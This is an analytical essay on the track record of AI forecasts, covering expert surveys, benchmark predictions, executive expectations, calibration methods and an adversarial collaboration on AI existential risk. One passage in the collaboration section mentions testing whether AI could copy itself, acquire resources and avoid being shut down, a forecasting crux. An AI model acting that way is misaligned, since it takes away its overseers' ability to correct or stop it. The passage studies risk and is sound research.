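Other records of AI forecasting are mixed. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, the AI researcher Brundage (2018) reports a Brier score of 0.22 for his own predictions, only slightly better than chance. He did best in areas he knew well and where he could extend a numerical trend, and worst where he relied on a few bullish experts or a vague sense that a subfield was hot. The forecasting site Metaculus has a longer record. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* covers 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones, and finds that the site's forecasts clearly beat naive baselines. It also disputes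 an earlier Brier score of 0.237 for the site, which came from a small subset of the questions.

### Forecasts that AI overtook early

The experts on the LEAP panel made a similar mistake more recently when they forecast the best accuracy any AI system would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. Their median forecasts were 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, already matching the median forecast for the end of 2030.

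The benchmark's problems change over time, and AI systems may score lower on later sets. But the question counts the best result on any set, so the answer can't now fall below 33%. Experts who were thinking of a typical set rather than the easiest one would have answered too low for that reason alone, though this is unlikely to explain an error of several years.

LEAP's forecasts of the task length that AI would reach by the end of 2026 were 3 to 3.5 hours on METR's measure, and AI had passed or nearly reached all of them before the survey closed on 11 May. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, the Forecasting Research Institute reported. That exceeded the public's forecast of 3 hours with more than seven months left in the year, and a further increase of 10–13% in task length would exceed the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts. Some people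 may have seen the new figure before they answered, and without their answers the medians might have been even lower.

AI progress sometimes falls short of forecasts. Forecasters who predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025 gave a median of 88% for the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, but the actual result was 81%. The best score was 72% when they answered, so they expected a gain of 16 points and the gain was 9. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives some of their arguments, which were reasonable: AI companies tune their models for this benchmark, and scores on a benchmark often rise quickly once they begin to climb.

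### The 2016 survey's tasks

The first ESPAI survey asked researchers about 32 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Levermore (2023) checked the answers of the people who had been asked for years, as of about five and a half years after the survey. (He looked for achievements made public by February 2023, a year later, because the survey called a task feasible if a well-funded laboratory could manage it within a year.) He judged that AI had achieved ten of the tasks, when the researchers' answers implied about nine. Sorting the tasks by the chance that the median answers gave them produces this record:

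| Chance of being feasible by then | Tasks | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 24 | 6 |
| 50–89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

The researchers' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. The score would have been 0.26 if they had made every date 1.5 times more distant, and 0.29 if they had made every date 1.5 times closer. Levermore concludes that they did fairly well.

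They did well on the total, but less well on which tasks would come first. Imagine a forecaster who somehow knew that AI would achieve 10 of the 32 tasks but had no idea which ones, and gave each a 31% chance. That forecaster's score would be

$$0.31 \times (1 - 0.31) \approx 0.21$$

which is the same as the researchers'. Their ordering wasn't worthless, since shuffling their forecasts among the tasks gave a score of 0.31, and Levermore's method hides some of their skill by rounding most probabilities down. But they gave low chances to several language and coding tasks that AI went on to achieve, such as writing simple Python programs and answering open-ended questions. They gave at least even chances to beating the best StarCraft players and folding laundry, and Levermore judged that AI had done neither.

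Those judgments are debatable. Levermore reversed two of the 32 after readers objected, which moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21. He also judged that AI could not yet write a high-school essay good enough for high marks, partly because a teacher had given two of ChatGPT's history essays at most 9 out of 20.

One reader made the more serious objection that researchers in the 2022 survey still put several milestones about five years away, including some that ChatGPT reached within months. If that's right, the 2016 group may just have been lucky. The 2023 survey offers some support for this. Grace and colleagues found that the forecast dates for 21 of the 32 tasks had moved earlier since 2022, but the other 11 had moved later, even though ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys.

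Half of the 2016 respondents estimated the chance of each milestone within ten years, or by the summer of 2026. The other half estimated how many years it would take to reach a given chance. Analysts can now score both formats against the same outcomes, and the scores could differ widely. For composing a song good enough for the American top 40, people asked for a year gave a median of ten years for a 50% chance, while people asked about ten years gave a median chance of 27.5%.

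### Theorems, open problems and papers

Researchers in the 2023 survey gave only six of the 39 tasks a less than even chance of being achieved by AI within ten years. They expected solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics to take the longest, with an even chance within 27 years. AI may already have done this. Alpöge says he worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems that the survey named as examples.

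The proof has passed independent software checks, but mathematicians still have to confirm that it proves the right statement. In the survey's task, the machine is also given a list of open problems and must solve one "without more input from humans", so the proof doesn't strictly count if Alpöge steered Claude towards it. Even then, the proof would make the task look feasible as the survey defines it, because a laboratory would only have to be able to do it within a year.

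Suppose it counts. The researchers weren't necessarily far off, because an event can arrive well before its 50% date without contradicting the forecast. On an exponential curve with a median of 27 years, the chance within three years is

$$1 - 2^{-3/27} \approx 7\%$$

The medians for the six slowest tasks were 12, 12, 17, 19, 22 and 27 years. Adding up the same calculation for all six gives 0.7, so researchers with curves like these should have expected slightly less than one of the tasks to be feasible by now. One success is unremarkable, and two or three would suggest that the forecasts were too slow. But the one success came on the task they thought would take longest, which is surprising. The exponential curve also makes their forecasts look better because it gives some probability even to the first year, whereas a researcher who thought that task was impossible before 2040 would have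 been wrong.

The LEAP experts answered a question with a lower bar, in which AI only had to help substantially with a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. If the proof stands, the quarter of experts who gave this less than a 30% chance will each have a Brier score above 0.49 on the question (lower is better), and the quarter who gave it more than 81% will each have a score below 0.04.

The survey's other mathematical task requires a machine to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems fit for today's top journals, and to come up with the theorems as well. Its 50% date was 2045, then 22 years away. The Riemann proof alone doesn't meet this standard, and it gives little indication of whether a system that solves one problem after enormous effort is close to doing so every week.

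The forecast was a 50% chance that AI could write a machine-learning paper good enough for a leading conference by 2042. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested a very similar task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished conference submissions, one per agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and more for computing. The agents did all the engineering without help. The submissions' original authors reviewed the agents' papers and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

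The agents seem to have failed because of poor judgment rather than a lack of technical skill. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the model credit unspent. They also asked other AI tools to review their drafts. The tools raised many of the complaints that human reviewers later made, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with a different model and got much the same result, but two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them.

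The survey's standard is lower than the one these reviewers applied. The paper only has to be one that "could be accepted", and acceptance is partly luck. One of the main AI conferences had two committees judge the same papers, and the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected the second time. Kirgis and colleagues also mention an AI-generated paper that a major language-research conference accepted in 2025, although people helped to prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. Somebody who reads the task literally could argue that AI has nearly done it already, sixteen years earlier than forecast, but most researchers would probably want more evidence than a single acceptance that may have been luck.

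### Did chief executives expect too much growth?

In 2024, chief executives surveyed by IBM were far too optimistic about AI's effect on growth. Business Today (2026) reports that 49% expected AI to be mainly driving growth by 2026. A year later 15% expected this, and in 2026 only 10% said it was happening.

All three figures refer to 2026, so they are more comparable than most. But the technology in the question may have changed. The article describes the 2024 question as about generative AI in one place and advanced AI in another, while the 2026 answer covers "advanced AI or agentic AI". It also doesn't say whether any of the same people answered each year, so part of the fall could come from a change in who took part.

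The 10% also isn't the share of companies that AI has helped to grow, because respondents seem to have chosen only one main use for AI. Piloting and experimenting was chosen by 53%, and efficiency and savings by 30%. A retailer that uses AI mostly to cut costs would fall into the 30% even if it had also gained customers through AI. In the same survey, nearly seven in ten chief executives said AI had begun to transform the core of their business.

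Most of the fall, 34 of the 39 points, came between the two forecasts, so chief executives had lowered their expectations long before the 2026 results. They still misjudged 2026, but growth was the smaller part of the error. In 2025, 51% expected efficiency and savings to be the main use and 15% expected growth, so 66% thought they would be past the experimental stage by 2026, but only 40% were. If the answer options stayed the same, the chief executives' main error was to underestimate how long their companies would keep running pilots.

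### Programmers who felt faster

Forecasts about individual work are easier to test, because an experimenter can compare the same people with and without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) did this for METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, the study that Patel raised with Amodei. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task.

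| | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The programmers' estimate afterwards is the most worrying number here, because they had just done the work and still got the direction of the effect wrong. Executives who report how much AI has helped their firms are usually further from the work, and have no comparison group.

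The experiment was small, and the 95% range for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. It also tested early-2025 tools on large, mature projects, where an expert who knows the code needs less help. In February 2026, METR reported that programmers from the original study now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but both ranges included no effect. METR didn't trust these figures much, because many programmers had become unwilling to do certain tasks without AI and kept them out of the experiment. Those were probably the tasks where AI helps most, so the true gain may be larger, and the programmers' forecast of 24% could have been about right for 2026.

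### Ranges that are too narrow

*Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) used the Duke survey, which now also includes questions about AI, to show that finance chiefs can be right on average and still be far too sure of their forecasts. Each quarter, they forecast the coming year's return on the American stock market. They also gave a low figure that they thought the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. If these ranges were well calibrated, the actual return would fall between the two figures 80% of the time. Over about ten years and more than 13,000 forecasts, it did so 36% of the time.

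These were far fewer than 13,000 separate tests, because everyone who answered in the same quarter was forecasting the same return. The period also included the 2008 crash. Even so, 36% is far below 80%. Finance chiefs who gave narrow ranges for the stock market also tended to give narrow ranges for their own companies' projects, and their companies invested and borrowed more.

Finance chiefs learned slowly from their mistakes. In *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020) followed finance chiefs who had answered several times. When the actual return fell outside someone's range, that person's next range was much wider, though usually still too narrow. The finance chiefs' central forecasts weren't systematically too high or too low.

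It would be optimistic to assume that executives are better calibrated about AI than about shares. Those who forecast the stock market had a new result to learn from every quarter, whereas someone who forecasts what AI will do to a company over three years may never get a clear result. The NBER survey also asked executives to choose one box rather than give a range, so it didn't measure how sure they were.

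### Dates decades away

Many predictions of human-level AI have already failed. For *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. They found no sign that forecasters tend to predict AI will arrive just in time for them to live to see it.

They also reported that experts' predictions closely resembled both non-experts' predictions and predictions that had already failed. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later pointed out an error in the graphs behind this comparison, so the comparison is weak evidence against today's experts. Most of the 95 predictions were also ones that somebody had chosen to publish, so they have the same problem as quotations from company heads.

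Surveys at least include people who don't expect dramatic progress soon. In Michie's 1972 poll, 18 of the 62 counted answers wrongly put adult-level machine intelligence within twenty years, but the largest group, 25 people, chose more than fifty years. Most of the computer scientists in that poll were therefore not especially naive about AI, despite the field's reputation for naivety.

One forecast date from the modern surveys has also passed. Grace and colleagues report that researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2025, and it didn't arrive. This tells us almost nothing about their accuracy, because something with a 10% chance of happening fails to happen nine times out of ten. A 1% forecast would have scored only slightly better, with a Brier score of 0.0001 instead of 0.01.

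The researchers' expected wait had shrunk to 18 years by the 2024 survey, so their later answers don't fit the pattern of a date that keeps receding. Eighteen years is still within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found forecasters favor. But even people who have said "twenty years" in every decade since 1950 could eventually be right, and their earlier failures wouldn't show whether their latest forecast is correct.

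### Early machines and late profits?

The idea that AI's abilities arrive early and its business benefits arrive late fits well with the results for mathematics benchmarks, competitive programming and the chief executives IBM surveyed. It doesn't fit laundry, StarCraft or SWE-bench Verified, where AI did worse than forecasters expected. AI's abilities seem to have arrived early in language, mathematics and some kinds of programming, but not in general.

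There is less evidence about the accuracy of business forecasts. IBM asked about the main use of AI rather than its results, and METR timed only sixteen programmers. The best business forecasts, those in the NBER study, run until about the end of 2028, so they can't be scored yet. Forecasters were also too optimistic on two questions outside AI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 and $3.50 a kilogram, respectively, in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the Forecasting Research Institute puts the actual figure at 0.01 million. Perhaps people underestimate what a laboratory can do with more computing power and overestimate how fast anyone can build plants or reorganize companies. This explanation is plausible,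 but only two energy questions and one series of surveys support it.

Timing also makes early arrivals easier to notice. Suppose researchers correctly give each of 100 tasks an even chance within ten years, with exponential curves. After three years AI will have done

$$100 \times (1 - 2^{-3/10}) \approx 19$$

of them. Anyone who checks at that point will find 19 tasks that came early and none that came late, because no task can be late until its date has passed. The researchers will look too cautious even though their forecasts were perfect. This matters for the Riemann proof and for LiveCodeBench Pro, which both count as surprises years before their dates. It matters much less for the 2022 tournament's benchmark questions, which had fixed dates and could have gone either way.

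People also choose which forecasts to check, and a large miss makes a better story than a forecast that was about right. Sarma and colleagues say there are too few resolved forecasts to measure anyone's calibration. They add that AI systems often max out leading benchmarks within two years, after which questions about those benchmarks no longer test anything. The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

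## What does disagreement say about how far to trust a confident forecast?

When people give different dates for the same event, some of them must be wrong, and the spread of their dates sets a minimum for their average error. The spread doesn't show whether the event will come earlier or later than they expect.

Suppose $N$ people forecast the year of an event. Person $i$ says $f_i$, the average of their answers is $\bar f$, and the event happens in year $y$. Then

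$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - \bar f)^2$$

The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. Each person's error is the difference between their forecast and the average forecast, plus the difference between the average forecast and the truth. When we square this sum and average over everyone, the cross terms cancel because differences from an average add up to zero, which leaves the variance plus the squared error of the average forecast.

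Take three people who say 2030, 2040 and 2080. Their average is 2050, and the variance of their forecasts is

$$\frac{(-20)^2 + (-10)^2 + 30^2}{3} \approx 467$$

The left side of the identity can't be negative, so the average squared error of the three people is at least 467. Their typical (root-mean-square) error is therefore at least about 22 years, whenever the event happens. If it happens in 2050, the average of their forecasts is exactly right, even though the closest of the three is off by ten years.

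If the event happens in 2035 instead, the average misses by 15 years and the typical individual error is 26 years, but two of the three people miss by only five. So the average always does at least as well as the typical forecaster, but some forecasters can do better. This would also be true of three people who picked their years at random, so it isn't evidence of skill. The identity also holds for probabilities, so the Brier score of the average probability is never worse than the forecasters' average Brier score.

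Now suppose that the three people are confident, and each gives a range they think is 90% likely to contain the date: 2027–2033, 2036–2044 and 2070–2090. The ranges don't overlap, so at most one of the three can be right, even though each person claimed a 90% chance of being right. An outsider can work this out today without knowing who is overconfident. A narrow range from any one of them therefore deserves little trust, unless there is good reason to think that person knows more than the other two.

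The three have to be forecasting the same event, though. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when an AI system first has some ability, when products and workplaces widely use it, and when it measurably changes the economy or society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after the first factories switched to electricity. Software can spread much faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the delay for AI may be shorter, but nobody knows by how much.

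### Late dates and safe agreement

Disagreement among experts is a reason to be less sure of any date for AGI, which makes early dates more plausible as well as late ones. It isn't evidence that AGI is a long way off, because the variance in the identity doesn't depend on $y$. Forecasts of 2030, 2040 and 2080 are equally spread out whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2080. Someone who felt certain that AGI would come in the 2050s, and then learned that well-informed people give dates from 2030 to 2080, should take 2030 more seriously than before. Sarma and colleagues point out that defense planners prepare for dangerous events without first agreeing on how likely they are.

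Nor does agreement show that forecasters are right. Suppose that everyone's forecast contains the same shared error, with a typical size of $\sigma_b$, plus an individual error of typical size $\sigma_e$ that is unrelated to anyone else's. The expected squared error of the average is then

$$\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{N}$$

Asking more people reduces only the effect of individual errors on the average forecast. If the shared error is typically 15 years, the individual error is 5 years and 100 people answer, the average will still typically miss by about 15 years, even though an outsider would see only that the forecasts mostly lie within a few years of each other.

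AI forecasters share a lot of information. Sarma and colleagues report that expert surveys, forecasting websites and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. The median forecast for AGI on Metaculus fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 model put AGI at around 2050, and with newer data, such models give about 2030. These methods don't seem very independent, although Sarma and colleagues think they are and that their agreement therefore strengthens the case. All three responded to the same new AI systems, and people who forecast on Metaculus can read the surveys and the models. If ChatGPT was good evidence that AGI was closer than people had thought, all three were right to move, but treating each move as separate confirmation counts the same evidence three times. Sarma and colleagues similarly point out that the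 companies that invest the most in AI often make the boldest forecasts, so their spending doesn't independently confirm what they predict.

In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. MIT researchers used this method in late 2025 to have 272 experts judge the risks of AI over three rounds, according to the trade publication IDM. Anonymity reduces the pressure to conform, and reading other people's reasons can correct simple mistakes. But if answers move closer together over the rounds, that is partly because everyone has read the same arguments, which helps only if the arguments are good.

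### Changing what shouldn't matter

A single group of people can also give two dates for one event. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put HLMI in 2040 when asked for a year and in 2057 when asked for probabilities. For two dates, the identity gives a minimum typical error of half the gap, here 8.5 years. The survey is therefore not precise enough to justify a company planning around 2047 rather than 2044.

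This suggests that any forecast can be tested by changing something about the question that shouldn't matter and seeing how far the answer moves. That distance is a rough minimum for the forecast's uncertainty. A large shift shows that the forecast is imprecise, but a small one is only weak evidence that it is reliable, since people who had all read the same date in a newspaper would also give steady answers.

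A forecast that fails may still show change over time, as the researcher surveys do, because they used the same two formats each time.

It isn't always obvious which changes shouldn't matter. Sarma and colleagues write that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as technical ability. That would make the gap between FAOL and HLMI a real difference between two events, but the survey asked only about feasibility in both cases. Elsewhere, they compare the FAOL date with HLMI as Müller and Bostrom defined it, which is a lower bar than the 2023 survey set. News reports can easily attach the wrong event to a date, since even a specialist review did.

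A defender of the surveys could reply that combining the two formats, as AI Impacts does for its headline date, cancels their errors. But suppose that $m$ is the date researchers would give after long and careful thought, $s$ is a bias that both formats share, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the biases of the two formats. The average of the two dates is

$$m + s + \frac{d_1 + d_2}{2}$$

The last term disappears only if the two biases are equal and opposite, and $s$ doesn't disappear even then. The survey shows only that $d_2 - d_1$ is 17 years, so we can't tell from it whether the average was too early or too late. If careful thought would have led the researchers to 2035, both formats produced dates that were too late, and the average was 13.5 years too late. If it would have led them to 2065, both formats produced dates that were too early, and the average was 16.5 years too early.

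The two formats could easily share a bias, because in both, busy people spend a minute or two on an event nobody has seen, using a definition they may read carelessly. Measurement errors tend to cancel when they are numerous and unrelated, but here there are only two formats, and the organizers chose them. Using both is still better than using one, because the average can't do worse than the typical format, and the gap between them is a reason not to expect precision. AI Impacts itself recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates and responding to them with more careful analysis rather than acting on the exact numbers.

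### Choosing whom to believe

When forecasts conflict, expertise is an imperfect guide to which one to trust. It does sometimes help. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment at a technical training institution in which teachers judged their own uncertainty on technical questions better than students did. But Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, reviewed 33 studies and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, meaning that the true values fell inside and outside their ranges about as often as they had said they would. The heads of AI companies, who are closest to the technology, also have commercial reasons to make bold predictions.

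Another option is to trust people with the best forecasting records. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the average question in one long-running comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters was open for only 214 days. It also cites research in which experts' 25-year forecasts beat simple extrapolation on some types of question, but were much less accurate than their forecasts over two years or less. So a good record is some reason to trust a longer-range forecast, but nobody has measured how much it should count for an unprecedented event. The superforecasters also did worse than the experts at forecasting AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament.

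An equal-weight average doesn't require deciding who the best forecaster is, and the identity guarantees that it will do at least as well as the typical member of the group. But the result still depends on who is in the group. For example, people from AGI conferences weighed heavily in Müller and Bostrom's pooled date.

### Weighting experts by test questions

Roger Cooke, one of the researchers behind the finding about 33 studies, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The analyst knows the answers and the experts don't. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, explains how it works. For each question, an expert usually gives three numbers: one that the answer has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance, and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four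 bins. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall into them. The analyst compares these shares, $p_k$, with the actual shares, $s_k$, over $N$ questions:

$$T = 2N\sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

$T$ is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a $T$ at least this large by bad luck. Here is how three invented experts would do on 20 questions:

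| True answers in each of the four bins | Share outside the expert's 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 10% | 1.00 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 30% | 0.10 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 50% | 0.0001 |

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the analyst multiplies the calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges. The product is the expert's weight, but anyone whose calibration score falls below a cutoff gets no weight. The final forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. If the ranges were equally narrow, the second expert in the table would get a tenth of the first one's weight, and the third would get almost none.

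*Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) tested its experts on past changes in food prices and then asked them to forecast future ones. The test questions closely resembled the forecasting questions, so it was reasonable to give more weight to the experts who did well on the test.

Cooke's method, which weights experts by their performance, has done well in comparisons, though some were biased in its favor. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* cites a review of 45 cases in which it beat equal weights 44 times. But the reviewers scored the results with the method's own formula, on the same questions that had been used to set the weights. Colson and Cooke conclude that the method is more accurate and more informative than equal weights overall, although Cooke is assessing his own method. Performance weights have also usually beaten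 equal weights when researchers tested them on questions that weren't used to set the weights.

For AI, the hard part is finding good test questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) recommends asking many questions, preferring predictions to questions about the past, and staying within the experts' field where possible. Questions about past AI results would partly test memory, since many researchers know last year's benchmark scores. Predictions avoid this problem, but the analyst has to wait for the answers. The most convenient predictions, those about next year's benchmark scores, also all depend on how fast the leading models improve.

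Calleo shows how much a shared cause of this kind can distort the scores. If the leading models improve unexpectedly fast, a well-calibrated expert can miss on every benchmark at once and look incompetent because of a single surprise. In simulations with related questions, the usual test rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. Adding more questions of the same kind helps less and less. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least $\rho$, then under Calleo's model any number of them is worth fewer than

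$$\frac{3.68}{\rho}$$

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.25, that is about 15, and with 0.5 it is about 7. Calleo offers a correction, but it requires an estimate of how closely the questions are related, and the scores of individual experts can depend heavily on that estimate.

Even a perfect set of benchmark questions would test only how well people predict benchmarks. Someone might predict them very well and have no idea how long hospitals will take to trust AI. Benchmark questions could therefore help to choose among forecasts for next year, but for the 2040s, nobody's forecast yet deserves much more weight than anyone else's. The best default is probably to average the forecasts of several different groups, weighting each group equally, and to give a range wide enough to include most of their dates.

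### Eight weeks of argument

Perhaps forecasters disagree because they haven't heard each other's arguments. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* cites Robert Aumann's theorem that ideally rational people who start with the same beliefs can't disagree if each knows what the others now think, and they all know that they know it. The paper also notes doubts about whether the theorem applies in practice, especially because real people don't start with the same beliefs.

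To test how far discussion could reduce disagreement, Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 22 people in April and May 2023 for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had each given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. The organizers expected this group to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%, counting both extinction and a collapse that left the human population tiny or extremely poor for at least a million years.

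The project lasted eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarize each other's views. The skeptics also read essays arguing that AI is dangerous and could question outside experts on AI risk.

| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end |
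|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The gap shrank by about a fifth, but discussion doesn't seem to have caused most of the change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were starting to talk about regulation.

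Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the remaining gap either. At the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists closely matched what the other side had written. The skeptics had also spent more time on the project and read extra material from the opposing side, so it is hard to argue that they hadn't heard the case for concern.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the long-term risk. They and the organizers proposed about 250 and made forecasts for the 33 most promising. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics would worry more if a group found this, and the concerned participants would worry less if none did. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer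 would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

That is partly a matter of arithmetic. People's current estimates should equal the average of the estimates they might later hold, weighted by how likely each one is. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant at 25% who sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event. Her estimate would fall to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't:

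$$0.20 \times 6.2\% + 0.80 \times 29.7\% = 25\%$$

By the same rule, a skeptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, because $0.10 \times 1\%$ is 0.1%. Skeptics with estimates that low can only expect to move by a fraction of a percentage point, however open-minded they are. Several events together might also close more of the gap than one, but the organizers didn't ask about combinations of events.

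The two sides gave similar answers to some large questions. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned participants a 40% chance, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery. They disagreed about speed. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median skeptic said 2450.

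One reader commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, that if a long argument fails to persuade smart people chosen for their good forecasting records, that is a strong sign the argument isn't good enough. But the skeptics' forecasting records mostly cover short-range questions, and their own main argument, that the world usually changes slowly, also failed to persuade most of the other side.

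The study was small, and the organizers chose people because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how discussion would affect typical experts. Open Philanthropy paid for it and recommended some of the concerned participants. But large changes of mind seem to be uncommon in adversarial collaborations generally. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) reports a survey of 29 scholars from 13 completed projects. In about 34% of their answers, the scholars described a change in beliefs. In 24% they described none, and in 41% they said it was complicated. Scholars who had given up partway weren't included, and they may have been even less willing to change their minds.

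### How to read a headline forecast

In an invented example from December 2026, a headline reads, "AI will replace most office workers by 2032, say experts." It is based on a poll by the organizers of a conference on office automation, who wrote to 400 past attendees and got 60 replies. They asked, "Assuming no new laws restrict AI, in what year will there be a 50% chance that AI can do most of the tasks in a typical office job?" The median answer was 2032. A reader can check the headline in five steps, by looking at the event, the condition, the question format, the respondents and their forecasting record.

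The question is about AI becoming able to do most tasks in an office job. "Replace most office workers" is a different event, which also requires companies to buy the software, trust it and decide that they no longer need the people. Real headlines also need checking against the event that was forecast. IDM's article on the MIT study opens with the risk of an "international catastrophe" within five years, but the experts' definition included any loss of more than $100 billion, as well as a million deaths.

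The headline leaves out the forecast's condition that no new laws restrict AI. If there is an 80% chance that this condition holds, the chance of the event by 2032 could be as low as $0.80 \times 50\% = 40\%$. It is unlikely to be above 50%, because restrictions would hardly speed AI up.

The format of the question matters too, since asking AI researchers for a year instead of a probability roughly halved the wait they forecast. If the same were true here, asking for a probability would have produced a wait of about twelve years instead of six, and the year in the headline would have been 2038. Respondents also named the year in which they saw an even chance, so the word "will" is too strong.

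The "experts" who gave 2032 or an earlier year could be as few as 30 people, all of whom had chosen to attend a conference on automating offices. The other 340 people invited may think differently. It also helps to check whether a report gives only one group's answer when there were several groups. IDM writes that an earlier tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3%, but that was the AI experts' median, and the superforecasters' median was far lower.

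The last step is to check whether these people, or others like them, have made forecasts that can already be checked against what happened. The conference-goers haven't, but other forecasters have, and they tended to expect AI to progress in mathematics and programming later than it did, and to benefit businesses sooner than it did. Office work has something in common with both, so these forecasters' record doesn't show whether to move the date earlier or later.

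An accurate headline would be "Half of 60 people who answered a conference poll see at least an even chance that AI could do most office tasks by 2032, if no new laws restrict it." This result is a reason to take seriously the possibility that AI could have this ability by the early 2030s, but it is not evidence of when office workers would lose their jobs.
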